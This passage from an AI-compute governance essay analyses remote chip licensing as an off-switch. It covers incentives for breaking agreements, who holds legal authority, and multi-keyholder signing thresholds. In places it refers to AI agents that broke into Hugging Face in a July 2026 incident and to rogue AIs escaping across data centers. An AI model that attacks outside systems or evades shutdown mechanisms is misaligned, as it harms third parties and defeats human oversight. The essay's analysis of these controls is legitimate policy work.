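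Unlike bombing, withholding licenses is easy to reverse. If only one side issues licenses, the target has to retaliate by other means, either restricting mineral exports or launching cyberattacks. If both sides issue licenses for each other's chips, the target can respond by withholding renewals too, then resume them when the other side does.

But both sides would need to be equally exposed. Suppose each has a fleet like the one in the example, but one side has secretly stored a reserve license for every chip. If both refuse renewals on the same day, the side with reserves can still do three times as much work as the other. That could tempt the better prepared side to start the dispute. Unlicensed chips would give a similar advantage, and China is installing more of them every year.

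Each side would also have to trust the mechanism in its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed it, that bloc might build in flaws that let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They describe a device with two security processors, one made by each bloc, that locks if the processors' outputs differ. A narrower veto, covering only training runs more ambitious than any before, would not affect armies and hospitals, but Aarne and Petrie consider it harder to build.

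### When would an agreement hold?

An agreement lasts only if neither side expects to gain by breaking it first. Aarne and Petrie set this out in a simple model of two rival blocs. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and use three other quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning a race to dominate AI, compared with cooperating.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both.
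- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins the race.

Losing the race counts as 0, as does a catastrophe. The agreement holds if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left side is what a bloc can expect from breaking the agreement, and 1 is the value of what it already has. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so the agreement holds as long as P(W|D), the bloc's estimated chance of winning if it breaks the agreement, is below about 0.74.

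Withholding licenses could push a bloc past that limit. If breaking the agreement gives it a 60% chance of winning, the left side is 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81 and the agreement holds. If it can also switch off its rival's chips while its own keep running, and this raises its chance to 90%, the left side becomes 1.35 × 0.9 ≈ 1.22 and breaking the agreement becomes the better choice. The 60% and 90% are invented, but the ability to switch off a rival's chips, though meant to enforce the agreement, would certainly make breaking it more attractive.

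If the rival could switch off the cheater's chips in return, the advantage might largely disappear. With an even chance of winning, the left side would be only 0.68. But a bloc that had secretly learned to run its own chips without licenses could still switch off its rival's chips and keep its advantage. The 90% case would then apply again, even though the agreement looked balanced on paper.

The table shows the left side of the condition for a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement fails wherever the figure is above 1.

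| Cheater's chance of winning | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.62 |

Sometimes the danger of a race is so great that cheating never pays, however good the cheater's chances. The hardest case is a certain win, where P(W|D) = 1. The condition is then U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

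If winning is worth 1.5, a government that believed the chance of catastrophe was above one in three would have little reason to race, even if it could switch off its rival. If winning is worth 2, the chance would have to be above one in two.

Nobody can measure these quantities. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because a race without any coordination should be more dangerous. Their 1.5 is a compromise between the figures for states that mainly want to keep what they have and states that would value every gain in territory and resources. Leaders' beliefs also matter, and a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will use a much lower figure than the researchers.

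The model also gives losing to a rival the same value as extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If a bloc valued defeat at 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. They also concede that the result for very high values of P(doom) is too simple, because a cheater with an overwhelming lead could give up some of that lead to proceed more safely.

Mistrust is a bigger problem, because the condition assumes that if one bloc keeps the agreement, its rival will too. Suppose cheating first would give either side a 70% chance of winning. With the same 1.5 and 10%, cheating first is worth 1.35 × 0.7, or about 0.95, which is less than the 1 each side gets if both keep the agreement, so the agreement should hold. But a bloc whose rival cheats first gets only 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.41. A bloc therefore does better by cheating first if it thinks there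 is more than about a 9% chance that its rival is about to cheat. If cheating first gave only a 60% chance of winning, that threshold would be about 41%.

States would often have grounds for a 9% suspicion. A data center might send its meter readings late, or a few hundred chips might go missing in transit. In the model, a bloc either cooperates or cheats, and any detected cheating ends the agreement. In practice, an issuer could respond to late readings by demanding an inspection or shortening the next licenses before it refused to sign any. The other side would need to know in advance that those steps came first.

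## Who could legitimately give the order?

No existing body has both the legal power to stop most of the world's AI chips and a good claim that their owners should accept its decision. The US government could probably cut off many foreign owners under laws it already has, but those owners had no say in the laws. A treaty body would have a better claim over the states that joined it, but none exists yet, and the most detailed draft treaty would let the body's two founders block orders against themselves.

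An order has legal authority if a law, treaty or contract permits it. It is legitimate if the people it hurts still have good reason to accept it. That depends on whether they agreed to the rules beforehand, whether they can hear the reasons and answer them, whether the issuer would treat its friends the same way, and whether anyone can overrule an issuer that abuses its power.

The United States had legal authority to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but the procedure it used was not very fair. The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions through "is informed" letters, which its regulations allow it to send privately to a single manufacturer (Cross, 2025, *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement*). Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of chips. The department did not have to publish its reasons or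 hear from the Chinese customers. If it handled operating licenses the same way, customers would lose the use of chips they had already paid for.

### The chip maker

A manufacturer could state in its sales contract when it would refuse to renew a license, and buyers would consent by signing. It also knows the chips better than any government does. Few people would object if it used this power against thieves. In 2022, looters took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, drove some of them to Chechnya and found that someone had locked them remotely.

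A buyer's consent means less when only a few companies make the product and all of them insist on the same clause. A company that rents the chips, or a hospital that relies on that company, never signed the contract. Manufacturers also have commercial interests in the outcome. Google and Amazon design AI chips and sell AI services that compete with their customers' services, and Nvidia owns shares in some of the companies that buy its chips. Any of them might treat a valued customer more leniently than a rival.

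A private company can also end up making decisions about war. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, no voter or court had authorized him to make that decision. It would be reasonable to let a chip maker refuse licenses for stolen chips or carry out another body's order, but not to let it decide on its own to stop a country's chips.

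### The US government

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control three kinds of movement: exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. If a company in Malaysia sends its American chips to China, that is a re-export. If it simply keeps running them where they are, nothing has moved, and the act gives the government much less to work with. (Chips that someone exported illegally are an exception, because the regulations forbid anyone who knows about the violation to use or service them.)

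Operating licenses would largely close this gap, because each renewal would be a new delivery. In December 2024 the Commerce Department clarified that "software keys" that let a customer use controlled hardware, or renew the right to use it, are subject to the same kind of export controls as the hardware. An operating license closely resembles such a key. The department could therefore require an export license for every operating license sent abroad, and then refuse the export licenses. It would need to claim power only over the American company that signs the operating license, not over the chip.

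The other main law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from outside the United States. He can then prohibit the "use" of property within American jurisdiction in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. That wording fits an order to an American issuer not to renew a Chinese company's licenses.

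Courts have set some limits on IEEPA. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok because the act doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of information and informational materials, even indirectly. A foreign company that used its chips to publish text or video might try the same argument.

The most important ruling is the US Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The case did not concern chips, but part of the reasoning would help a government that refused licenses. The majority treated tariffs as a way of raising revenue, which the act never mentions, though the act does mention prohibiting the use of property. Refusing to renew a license raises no revenue, but a government that charged foreigners a fee for each renewal would have a weaker argument.

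Opponents of a refusal could also cite Chief Justice John Roberts's observation in the decision that "until now no President has read IEEPA to confer such power", as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). No president has used the act to switch off computers in dozens of countries either. But only three justices relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress for powers of vast economic importance. Three others reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. A narrow order against one hostile state's companies would probably survive a court challenge, but a worldwide shutdown would be much harder to defend.

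Neither law is much use inside the United States. A chip that an American company owns and runs at home involves no export and usually no foreign property. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a test at an American company, so it would have been hard to call a mainly foreign threat. Yet five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to stop their chips.

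The best argument for letting the United States decide is that it could act soon and has elected leaders, a legislature and independent courts. But foreign owners can't vote in American elections, and some domestic checks are weak. The export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court. Congress can vote to end an IEEPA emergency, but the president can veto its resolution, so ending one may take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

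### A coalition of supplier states

The United States could share the decision with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other places whose companies the chip industry depends on. That would make it harder for any one government to use refusals as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments set up after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its 48 members set common rules for nuclear exports by consensus.

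A chip coalition might have no legal power of its own. Each member would then have to act through its own export laws, and a court in one country might block what the others had approved. Members also wouldn't have equal influence in practice. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after American pressure, so even a unanimous vote could be one government's decision.

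The countries that buy the chips would still have no vote. Supplier countries would be setting rules for everyone else, and might also be protecting their own AI companies. They could answer part of this objection by giving buyers seats in the coalition, or by promising renewals to any state that met published conditions. If they did both, the coalition would start to look like a treaty body.

### The UN Security Council

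The Security Council has the widest legal authority of any candidate. If it decides under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a situation threatens international peace, Article 41 allows it to order measures short of force, including the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" and of communications. Refusing operating licenses would easily qualify as such a measure. Nearly every state has joined the UN and agreed to obey these decisions, even where another treaty conflicts with them.

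The UN Security Council can act quickly when its members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo four days later. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto an order to refuse renewals. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, can therefore block any order against themselves or an ally they choose to protect, including one meant to enforce a training pause. The Council might order a refusal against a small state or a criminal group. It might even act against a rogue AI, since all five members would be in danger.

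The veto can also keep an order in force. The embargo on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could block. The main civilian sanctions lasted until 2003, long after many governments had concluded that the sanctions were hurting ordinary Iraqis more than Iraq's rulers. An order on chips should therefore expire unless the Council votes to extend it.

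### A treaty body

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe institutions that could give such an order. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. Under it, a technical body led by a director-general would track chips and approve training. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities in a model, the technical body could pause that training run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe. In an emergency, the director-general could also tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

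The draft also sets deadlines for handling accusations. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Council can approve an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the Council may demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

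States would have consented to all this by joining, and an accused state would get a chance to answer. But inspections and other active decisions of the Council need consensus, so the United States and China could each prevent a finding against itself. Each could also veto a pause ordered by the technical body, while smaller members would have neither power.

Scher and colleagues would partly get around this deadlock by letting any member alone take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It would publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

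Operating licenses appear in the draft treaty's commentary only as an option for discouraging withdrawal. Several members would have to approve each chip's continued operation, and could stop approving the chips of a state that left. Scher and colleagues left this out of the treaty text in favour of minimal deterrence. The omission is odd, since the text allows members to bomb a data center, and refusing to renew licenses would be a less violent step to require first.

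The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has a similar power under its founding statute. If inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, they report to the director-general, who informs the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board tells the state to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can suspend nuclear assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment supplied under the agency's arrangements.

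Scher and colleagues model their Executive Council on the IAEA Board, but the Council's two members would both have to agree, so neither could be overruled. The Board decides most questions by majority, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

The Board's practical powers are weak, however. It first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but it suspended 22 technical aid projects there only in March 2007, after the Security Council had restricted such aid. Iran enriched uranium with its own machines, so losing the projects did not stop it. A demand to return equipment also works only if the state hands it over. Refusing to renew a chip license would take effect without the state's cooperation, which is why a government might hesitate to give the Board's successor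 that power.

A treaty body could earn some trust through its routine work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body would have to approve the design of the security hardware, keep a register of AI chips, and watch the factories, perhaps with one representative of each major bloc on site. A state would have more reason to accept an order if its own officials had helped check the mechanism and the evidence.

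### Acting without UN approval

Even if the Security Council is deadlocked and no treaty covers the dispute, a state may take unfriendly measures that break no legal obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives embargoes and the withdrawal of aid as examples. If a government had never promised to renew another state's licenses, refusing to renew them might need no further justification. International law therefore protects a chip owner best when a treaty or trade agreement guarantees renewals.

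Where there is such a guarantee, a state can break it lawfully as a countermeasure, meaning a normally illegal step that answers an earlier illegal act. The Commission set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty. As Tams (2002) records, the UN General Assembly merely took note of them and commended them to governments, though international courts often rely on them. The main conditions are:

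- **A prior wrong.** The target must actually have broken an international obligation. A sincere but mistaken belief is no excuse, and a state that gets this wrong acts "at its peril".
- **Notice.** The injured state must first demand that the target comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before making that announcement.
- **Proportion.** The response must match the injury, taking account of how serious the violation was and which rights are involved. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
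- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the state must choose measures it can undo. The aim is to make the target comply, not to punish it, and the measures must end when it does.

Two older disputes show how courts and tribunals have judged whether a response is proportionate. In the 1970s France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted the order although it would have cost the French more, after also weighing the principle at stake for American aviation. Later, Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube to run its own version. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

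### A state that broke a pause it had joined

A secret training run above an agreed limit would be a prior wrong. The other members could probably all claim to be injured, as they could if a state cheated on a disarmament treaty, because each had held back on the understanding that the others would too. They would demand an end to the run, give notice and offer talks. Since the cheater might use that time to collect reserve licenses, they could argue for an immediate temporary hold, much as the Commission allows a state to freeze assets before their owner moves them.

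Whether a refusal was proportionate would depend on which chips it covered. If the run used 20,000 of the state's 100,000 chips, refusing to renew the licenses for those 20,000 would be easy to defend. Refusing to renew all 100,000 would be harder to defend, especially if hospitals depended on the other 80,000. But the members might not know which 20,000 were involved, or the state might keep moving the work to other chips. A wider refusal would then be easier to justify if the members offered to renew the licenses for any chips that inspectors had cleared.

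Refusing renewals is easy to reverse, but nobody can give back the computing time lost in the meantime, and the issuer would be responsible if the accusation proved false. If it wrongly refused the whole fleet for 90 days, with staggered 90-day licenses and no reserves, the state would lose 45 full-fleet days. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to

100,000 chips × 45 days × 24 hours × $2 = $216 million,

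before counting the harm to businesses and patients.

The members would also have to end the refusal once the state had stopped the run and remedied the violation. If the state stopped the run but kept the finished model, they could continue until it provided a remedy, such as deleting the model. They would have to suspend the refusal if the run had stopped and a court with power to bind both sides was hearing the dispute, provided the state cooperated with the court.

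The treaty could replace most of these rules with its own. If it listed the violations that would lead to refusal, members would have agreed to the consequence in advance, and nobody would need to justify a refusal as a countermeasure. The treaty could also protect third countries. A countermeasure does not excuse breaking a promise to an innocent state, so if the violator's companies ran chips in a neighbouring member's territory, that neighbour might still have a right to have those chips' licenses renewed.

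### A state that never joined

A treaty binds only its members, so a state that never joined the pause doesn't break it by training a large model. Other governments can take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken international law. They might argue that this state had failed in its general duty not to let people use its territory to harm other countries. That argument would be fairly strong after an AI had escaped and attacked someone, but much weaker if the training was merely risky.

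A state could face countermeasures for breaking a pause it had joined, but not for refusing to join. A treaty could correct this imbalance by promising renewals only to members. If no other agreement guaranteed the outsider's licenses, refusing to renew them would then be retorsion, and every government would know that it could lose its licenses by staying out. The outsider could still complain that the members had used their control of the chip market to force it to sign. Its complaint would carry more weight if the members had kept the best models for themselves.

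The MIRI draft goes much further by allowing Protective Actions against outsiders. It appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject striking first against a danger that is still developing. Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not give up an outsider's rights.

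### When necessity might excuse it

In an emergency, a government might invoke necessity, which can excuse breaking an obligation even to a state that has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be the "only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. A state also can't rely on necessity if it helped cause the danger.

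Lawyers treat the plea of necessity with suspicion because a government can use it against innocent countries. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article on how necessity applies to cyber operations, stresses the high risk of abuse and quotes the jurist James Crawford, who placed necessity at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates. Declaring war would not make the plea easier to use. According to the ICRC's *Necessity defence*, the law of armed conflict already takes emergencies into account, so a state cannot plead necessity under it unless a rule expressly allows this.

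A plea of necessity based on the July 2026 attack would have failed. OpenAI could stop its own agents, so refusing other countries' licenses was not the only way to end the danger. The United States might also have struggled to make the plea because the attack began at an American company it had failed to regulate. And relying on 90-day licenses to stop a danger makes it harder to argue that the danger is imminent.

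Necessity would fit better if a rogue AI were spreading through data centers in many countries and nobody could tell which ones. A short hold on renewals might then be excusable even if it affected states with no connection to the AI's developer. The issuer would have to exempt essential services where it could and resume renewals once investigators had narrowed the search. It might still owe compensation for losses caused by the hold, a question the Commission left open.

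A security exception in World Trade Organization rules lets members take action they consider necessary for their essential security in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that WTO panels cannot review such claims, but panels have not accepted this view. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. Refusing to renew licenses during a major AI attack by another state would have a good chance of meeting that standard, but refusing in order to win a tariff dispute would not.

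If a country instead claims to be answering a breach of WTO rules, it needs permission from the WTO's dispute settlement body before it can retaliate, according to the International Law Commission. All this assumes that WTO rules cover operating licenses, which is uncertain because governments wrote those rules mainly for goods and services that cross borders, not for files that keep chips working after they are sold.

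### Minimum safeguards

Whoever gives the order, four rules would make it harder to abuse. The issuer should publish in advance what can trigger a refusal, put a time limit on every order, let an independent panel overturn it, and tell those affected what it has done and why.

Published triggers are easy to write for a training pause, because inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds the agreed limit. They are harder to write for sudden incidents. Nobody in June 2026 would have drafted a rule about test agents breaking into Hugging Face. The issuer could use more general triggers, such as an AI attacking systems outside its developer's control when the developer cannot show within 24 hours that the attack has stopped. The issuer should also list reasons that never justify a refusal, including trade disputes and criticism of its government.

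A time limit suits an emergency order. Each order could lapse after 30 days unless the decision-makers vote again, as the MIRI draft provides for urgent changes to its limits. With no reserves, a fleet on staggered 90-day licenses would lose about 17% of its computing over those 30 days, compared with 88% on weekly licenses, so orders should be shorter when licenses are shorter. The issuer must also be required to resume signing licenses when the order lapses, as at the end of a training pause.

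Review must be fast to be useful. In the American tariff cases, a trade court ruled against the government in May 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force for almost nine more months, until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026, because the courts had put the earlier rulings on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026). With a delay that long, the last chip in the example fleet would have stopped after three months, and the owner would have waited almost six more for a final ruling in its favor. A panel that was already in place could hear the case within, say, 14 days, by which time about 16% of the chips on 90-day licenses would have stopped. In an emergency, the panel would have to hear the case after the order took effect rather than before.

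Review also requires evidence, some of which will be secret. An American appeals court dealt with a similar problem in 2014, after President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. An issuer could follow the same rule and let cleared members of the panel read the rest. Foreign governments would trust this more if some of the panel's members were not citizens of the issuer's country.

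Notice is the hardest requirement to meet in an emergency. If the issuer announced a refusal before it took effect, operators might rush to collect reserve licenses, and a rogue AI would have more time to escape. Giving no notice would also be dangerous, because operators might mistake the refusal for a breakdown. The issuer could stop signing licenses first, then send a signed notice within hours that lists the refused chips, how long the refusal will last, and how to request an exemption. A hospital could then apply before its last license ran out.

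## How many keyholders should it take to stop the chips?

No single number of required signatures works for emergencies, training pauses and sanctions alike. If five states shared the signing power, requiring three or four of them to sign each license would be sensible for emergencies, but it would work poorly for a training pause or a sanction, because some keyholders may want to keep their own chips running.

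### Counting refusals

Under k-of-n signing, a chip accepts a license only if at least k of the n keyholders have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a short program for checking firmware updates this way, and the same steps would work for licenses. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and then goes through the signatures. It skips any from a signer who isn't on the authorised list and any repeat signature from the same signer. It checks each of the others against that signer's public key and accepts the file once it has counted k valid signatures.

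The keyholders stop a chip by leaving it with fewer than k signatures, which takes

n − k + 1 refusals.

Suppose there are five keyholders, and the chips need signatures from k of them to keep running. If k = 1, the chips stop only if all five refuse to sign. If k = 5, a single refusal stops them. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators. With five keyholders, that means four signatures, so two refusals would stop the chips.

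If every government in a group had to sign each license renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. Ansari writes that requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments could reduce any single party's control over an off-switch, but only the majority rule would do that.

A keyholder that doesn't answer has the same effect as one that refuses. Its staff may be on strike, its computers may be down, or its ministers may still be arguing. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of shared control over training runs. Shared control has no prototype, and Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness.

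### Five keyholders and two kinds of mistake

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in normal times and an 80% chance of rightly refusing in a real emergency, and that each decides independently. At k = 5, a wrongful stop happens unless all five sign, so its probability is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 22.6%. At k = 3, it takes three, four or five wrongful refusals:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

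| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 73.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 32.8% |

The risk of a wrongful stop accumulates. If the 5% applied to each quarter, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in five years would be 99% at k = 5, 37% at k = 4 and 2.3% at k = 3. Long licenses would limit the damage. If the keyholders corrected a mistake within three days, only about 3% of the example fleet would have stopped.

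The best k depends on how common emergencies are. Take the invented figures from the discussion of dangerous incidents, in which a stop costs $10 billion and averts $300 billion of harm if the threat is real. Missing a real emergency then loses a net $290 billion. If one quarter in 100 brings an emergency, the expected loss per quarter, in billions of dollars, is

0.99 × (chance of a wrongful stop) × 10 + 0.01 × (chance of missing an emergency) × 290.

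The loss is about $0.18 billion at k = 3 and $0.24 billion at k = 4, compared with roughly $2 billion at either extreme of k. If an emergency occurs in one quarter out of 20, k = 4 has the lower loss, at $0.31 billion compared with $0.85 billion at k = 3.

### Keyholders who vote together

Real keyholders would not decide independently. Allies share intelligence, so one false report could mislead several of them at once. A state that depends on another for its defence may also find it hard to sign a license its protector has refused.

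Suppose three of the five keyholders are allies who always decide alike, and the same 5% and 80% chances apply to their joint decision. At k = 3, the chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.12% to 5%, about 43 times as high, while the chance of stopping the chips in a real emergency falls from 94.2% to 80%. The other two keyholders no longer affect the outcome, because the allies' three signatures are enough to make the license valid, and if the allies refuse, the others can supply only two. Control would appear to be shared but would rest with whichever government leads the alliance.

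Giving keys to more of that government's allies would increase n without adding independent judgement. Adding rivals would help with false alarms, but a rival may sign whatever the evidence. If the dangerous AI belongs to a company from one of the five states, that state might always sign to protect it. If it does, and the other four still decide independently, the chance of stopping the chips in a real emergency falls to zero at k = 1, 82% at k = 3 and 97% at k = 4.

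### One signature from any major state

Aarne and Petrie suggest the k = 1 rule for operating licenses as a protection against abuse. A license from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. No government acting alone could use the mechanism to settle a trade dispute or punish a critic.

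The same rule works poorly as an emergency pause, because on the figures above, five independent keyholders would stop the chips in only about a third of real emergencies. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) also mention the alternatives of requiring signatures from a majority or all of a set of governments, which they say would ensure international accountability.

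When one signature is enough, a keyholder could also cheat by publicly joining a refusal while secretly sending licenses to its own data centers. Petrie and colleagues note that a government can easily prove it has issued a license by showing it, but proving that it hasn't is much harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the same point about firmware updates, and says the proof would probably need evidence from every device that holds a copy of the private key. A higher k makes secret signing harder because the keyholder would need others to sign secretly too.

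### When firmware approvals run out

Aarne and Petrie propose a different signing rule for firmware. An operating license covers one chip, whereas firmware contains the rules that all the chips follow, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In their basic scheme, every member of a small group of "approvers", mostly major states, must sign each new firmware version. Smaller states could share one seat as a bloc.

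Requiring unanimity lets each approver block rules aimed at it, but it also delays new rules until the approver least worried about the risk agrees. If firmware never expired, a failure to agree would do no immediate harm, because the chips would keep running under the old rules. But owners could then avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each version expire, perhaps after one month at first and later after three. A chip with expired firmware would lock.

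If a disagreement about rules kept the approvers from agreeing on the next version, the current one would expire and every chip would eventually lock, including chips with valid operating licenses. Any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. The most dangerous refusal would come from a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism, because only its rivals' chips would then lock.

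Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let fewer approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. They also consider letting a single approver do it, but then a state could sign a stricter new version along with everyone else, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder but brings back some of the hostage problem. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands.

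They offer two further defences against secret extensions:

- Chips could attest to the firmware version they are running. A state might still claim that some of its chips had gone missing and so couldn't report.
- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

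The approvers could instead vote on new firmware, with k of n votes needed to approve it and some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block a change by itself. They say this takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1, because n − k refusals would still leave the k votes needed for approval.

The rule for approving firmware can override the rule for signing licenses. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware holds the public key used to check each license, so whoever can change the firmware can change who signs licenses and how many signatures they need. If any three of five states could approve new firmware, those three could drop a rule that all five must sign licenses. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by building the public keys into the chip's circuits, but then nobody could replace a keyholder on existing chips, even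 if its government collapsed.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default, as the United Nations sanctions on Iran show. A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, much as one signature keeps the chips running at k = 1. Under the Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear agreement, however, if a party to the agreement reported a significant breach, the old sanctions returned unless the Council passed a new resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). One permanent member could therefore veto the relief, much as one refusal stops the chips at k = 5. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the drafters designed it this way so that no veto could prevent the sanctions from returning.

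Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The vote to continue the sanctions relief failed that September, and the sanctions returned. Before the vote, Russia objected that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for using the procedure, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A government that thinks sanctions are invalid can go on trading, but a chip whose license isn't renewed won't run even if its owner thinks the refusal is invalid.

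### A baseline nobody can withdraw

One way to make a deadlock less damaging is to let chips fall back to limited use instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It would allow some computing whatever the keyholders did. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds:

- **Small-scale computing.** A chip could run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small enough group with slow enough connections to the outside. The limit might match what criminals could get anyway by buying consumer chips.
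- **Approved workloads.** Authorities could sign a particular job as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Chips in larger groups could then run that job forever without a license.

A hospital using an approved model would not need an exemption in an emergency. States might also accept a rule under which others could outvote them, since they would no longer lose all their computing if they lost a vote. Petrie and colleagues even imagine that most inference chips would work without an operating license, and that owners would apply for one only to develop new models.

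The limit on small-scale computing is hard to set. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a generous baseline would leave little for the rules to govern, while a very low one would be almost the same as having no baseline. The 128 connected chips in the earlier example could run useful services for a hospital or a business, but they could also reach the MIRI training limit within a year. A limit of 16 chips would be much safer, but many large models wouldn't run well on so few.

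Mistakes in the baseline would also be permanent. If it had a security flaw, nobody could force owners to install a repair, because the baseline is meant to prevent anyone from imposing changes to it. If an approved model turned out years later to help people make weapons, its approval would still stand. Someone would have to decide who may approve workloads, since a state that could approve its own might exempt itself from the international rules. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology and might have to come later.

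A baseline would also weaken the emergency pause. An AI agent that can run on a small group of chips could keep running there after every license had expired, and no keyholder could stop it.

### Stolen and lost keys

A thief needs k keys to forge a license, so a high k protects against theft. But a lost key has the same effect as a keyholder who permanently refuses to renew, and losing n − k + 1 of the n keys would stop the chips for good. With five keys and k = 5, one careless keyholder could cause this by losing a key. Lowering k to 1 would keep the chips running even if four keys were lost, but a thief would need to steal only one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* assumes that a central authority issues all the licenses. If that authority used a single key, a thief who stole it could forge licenses, and losing it would stop the chips permanently.

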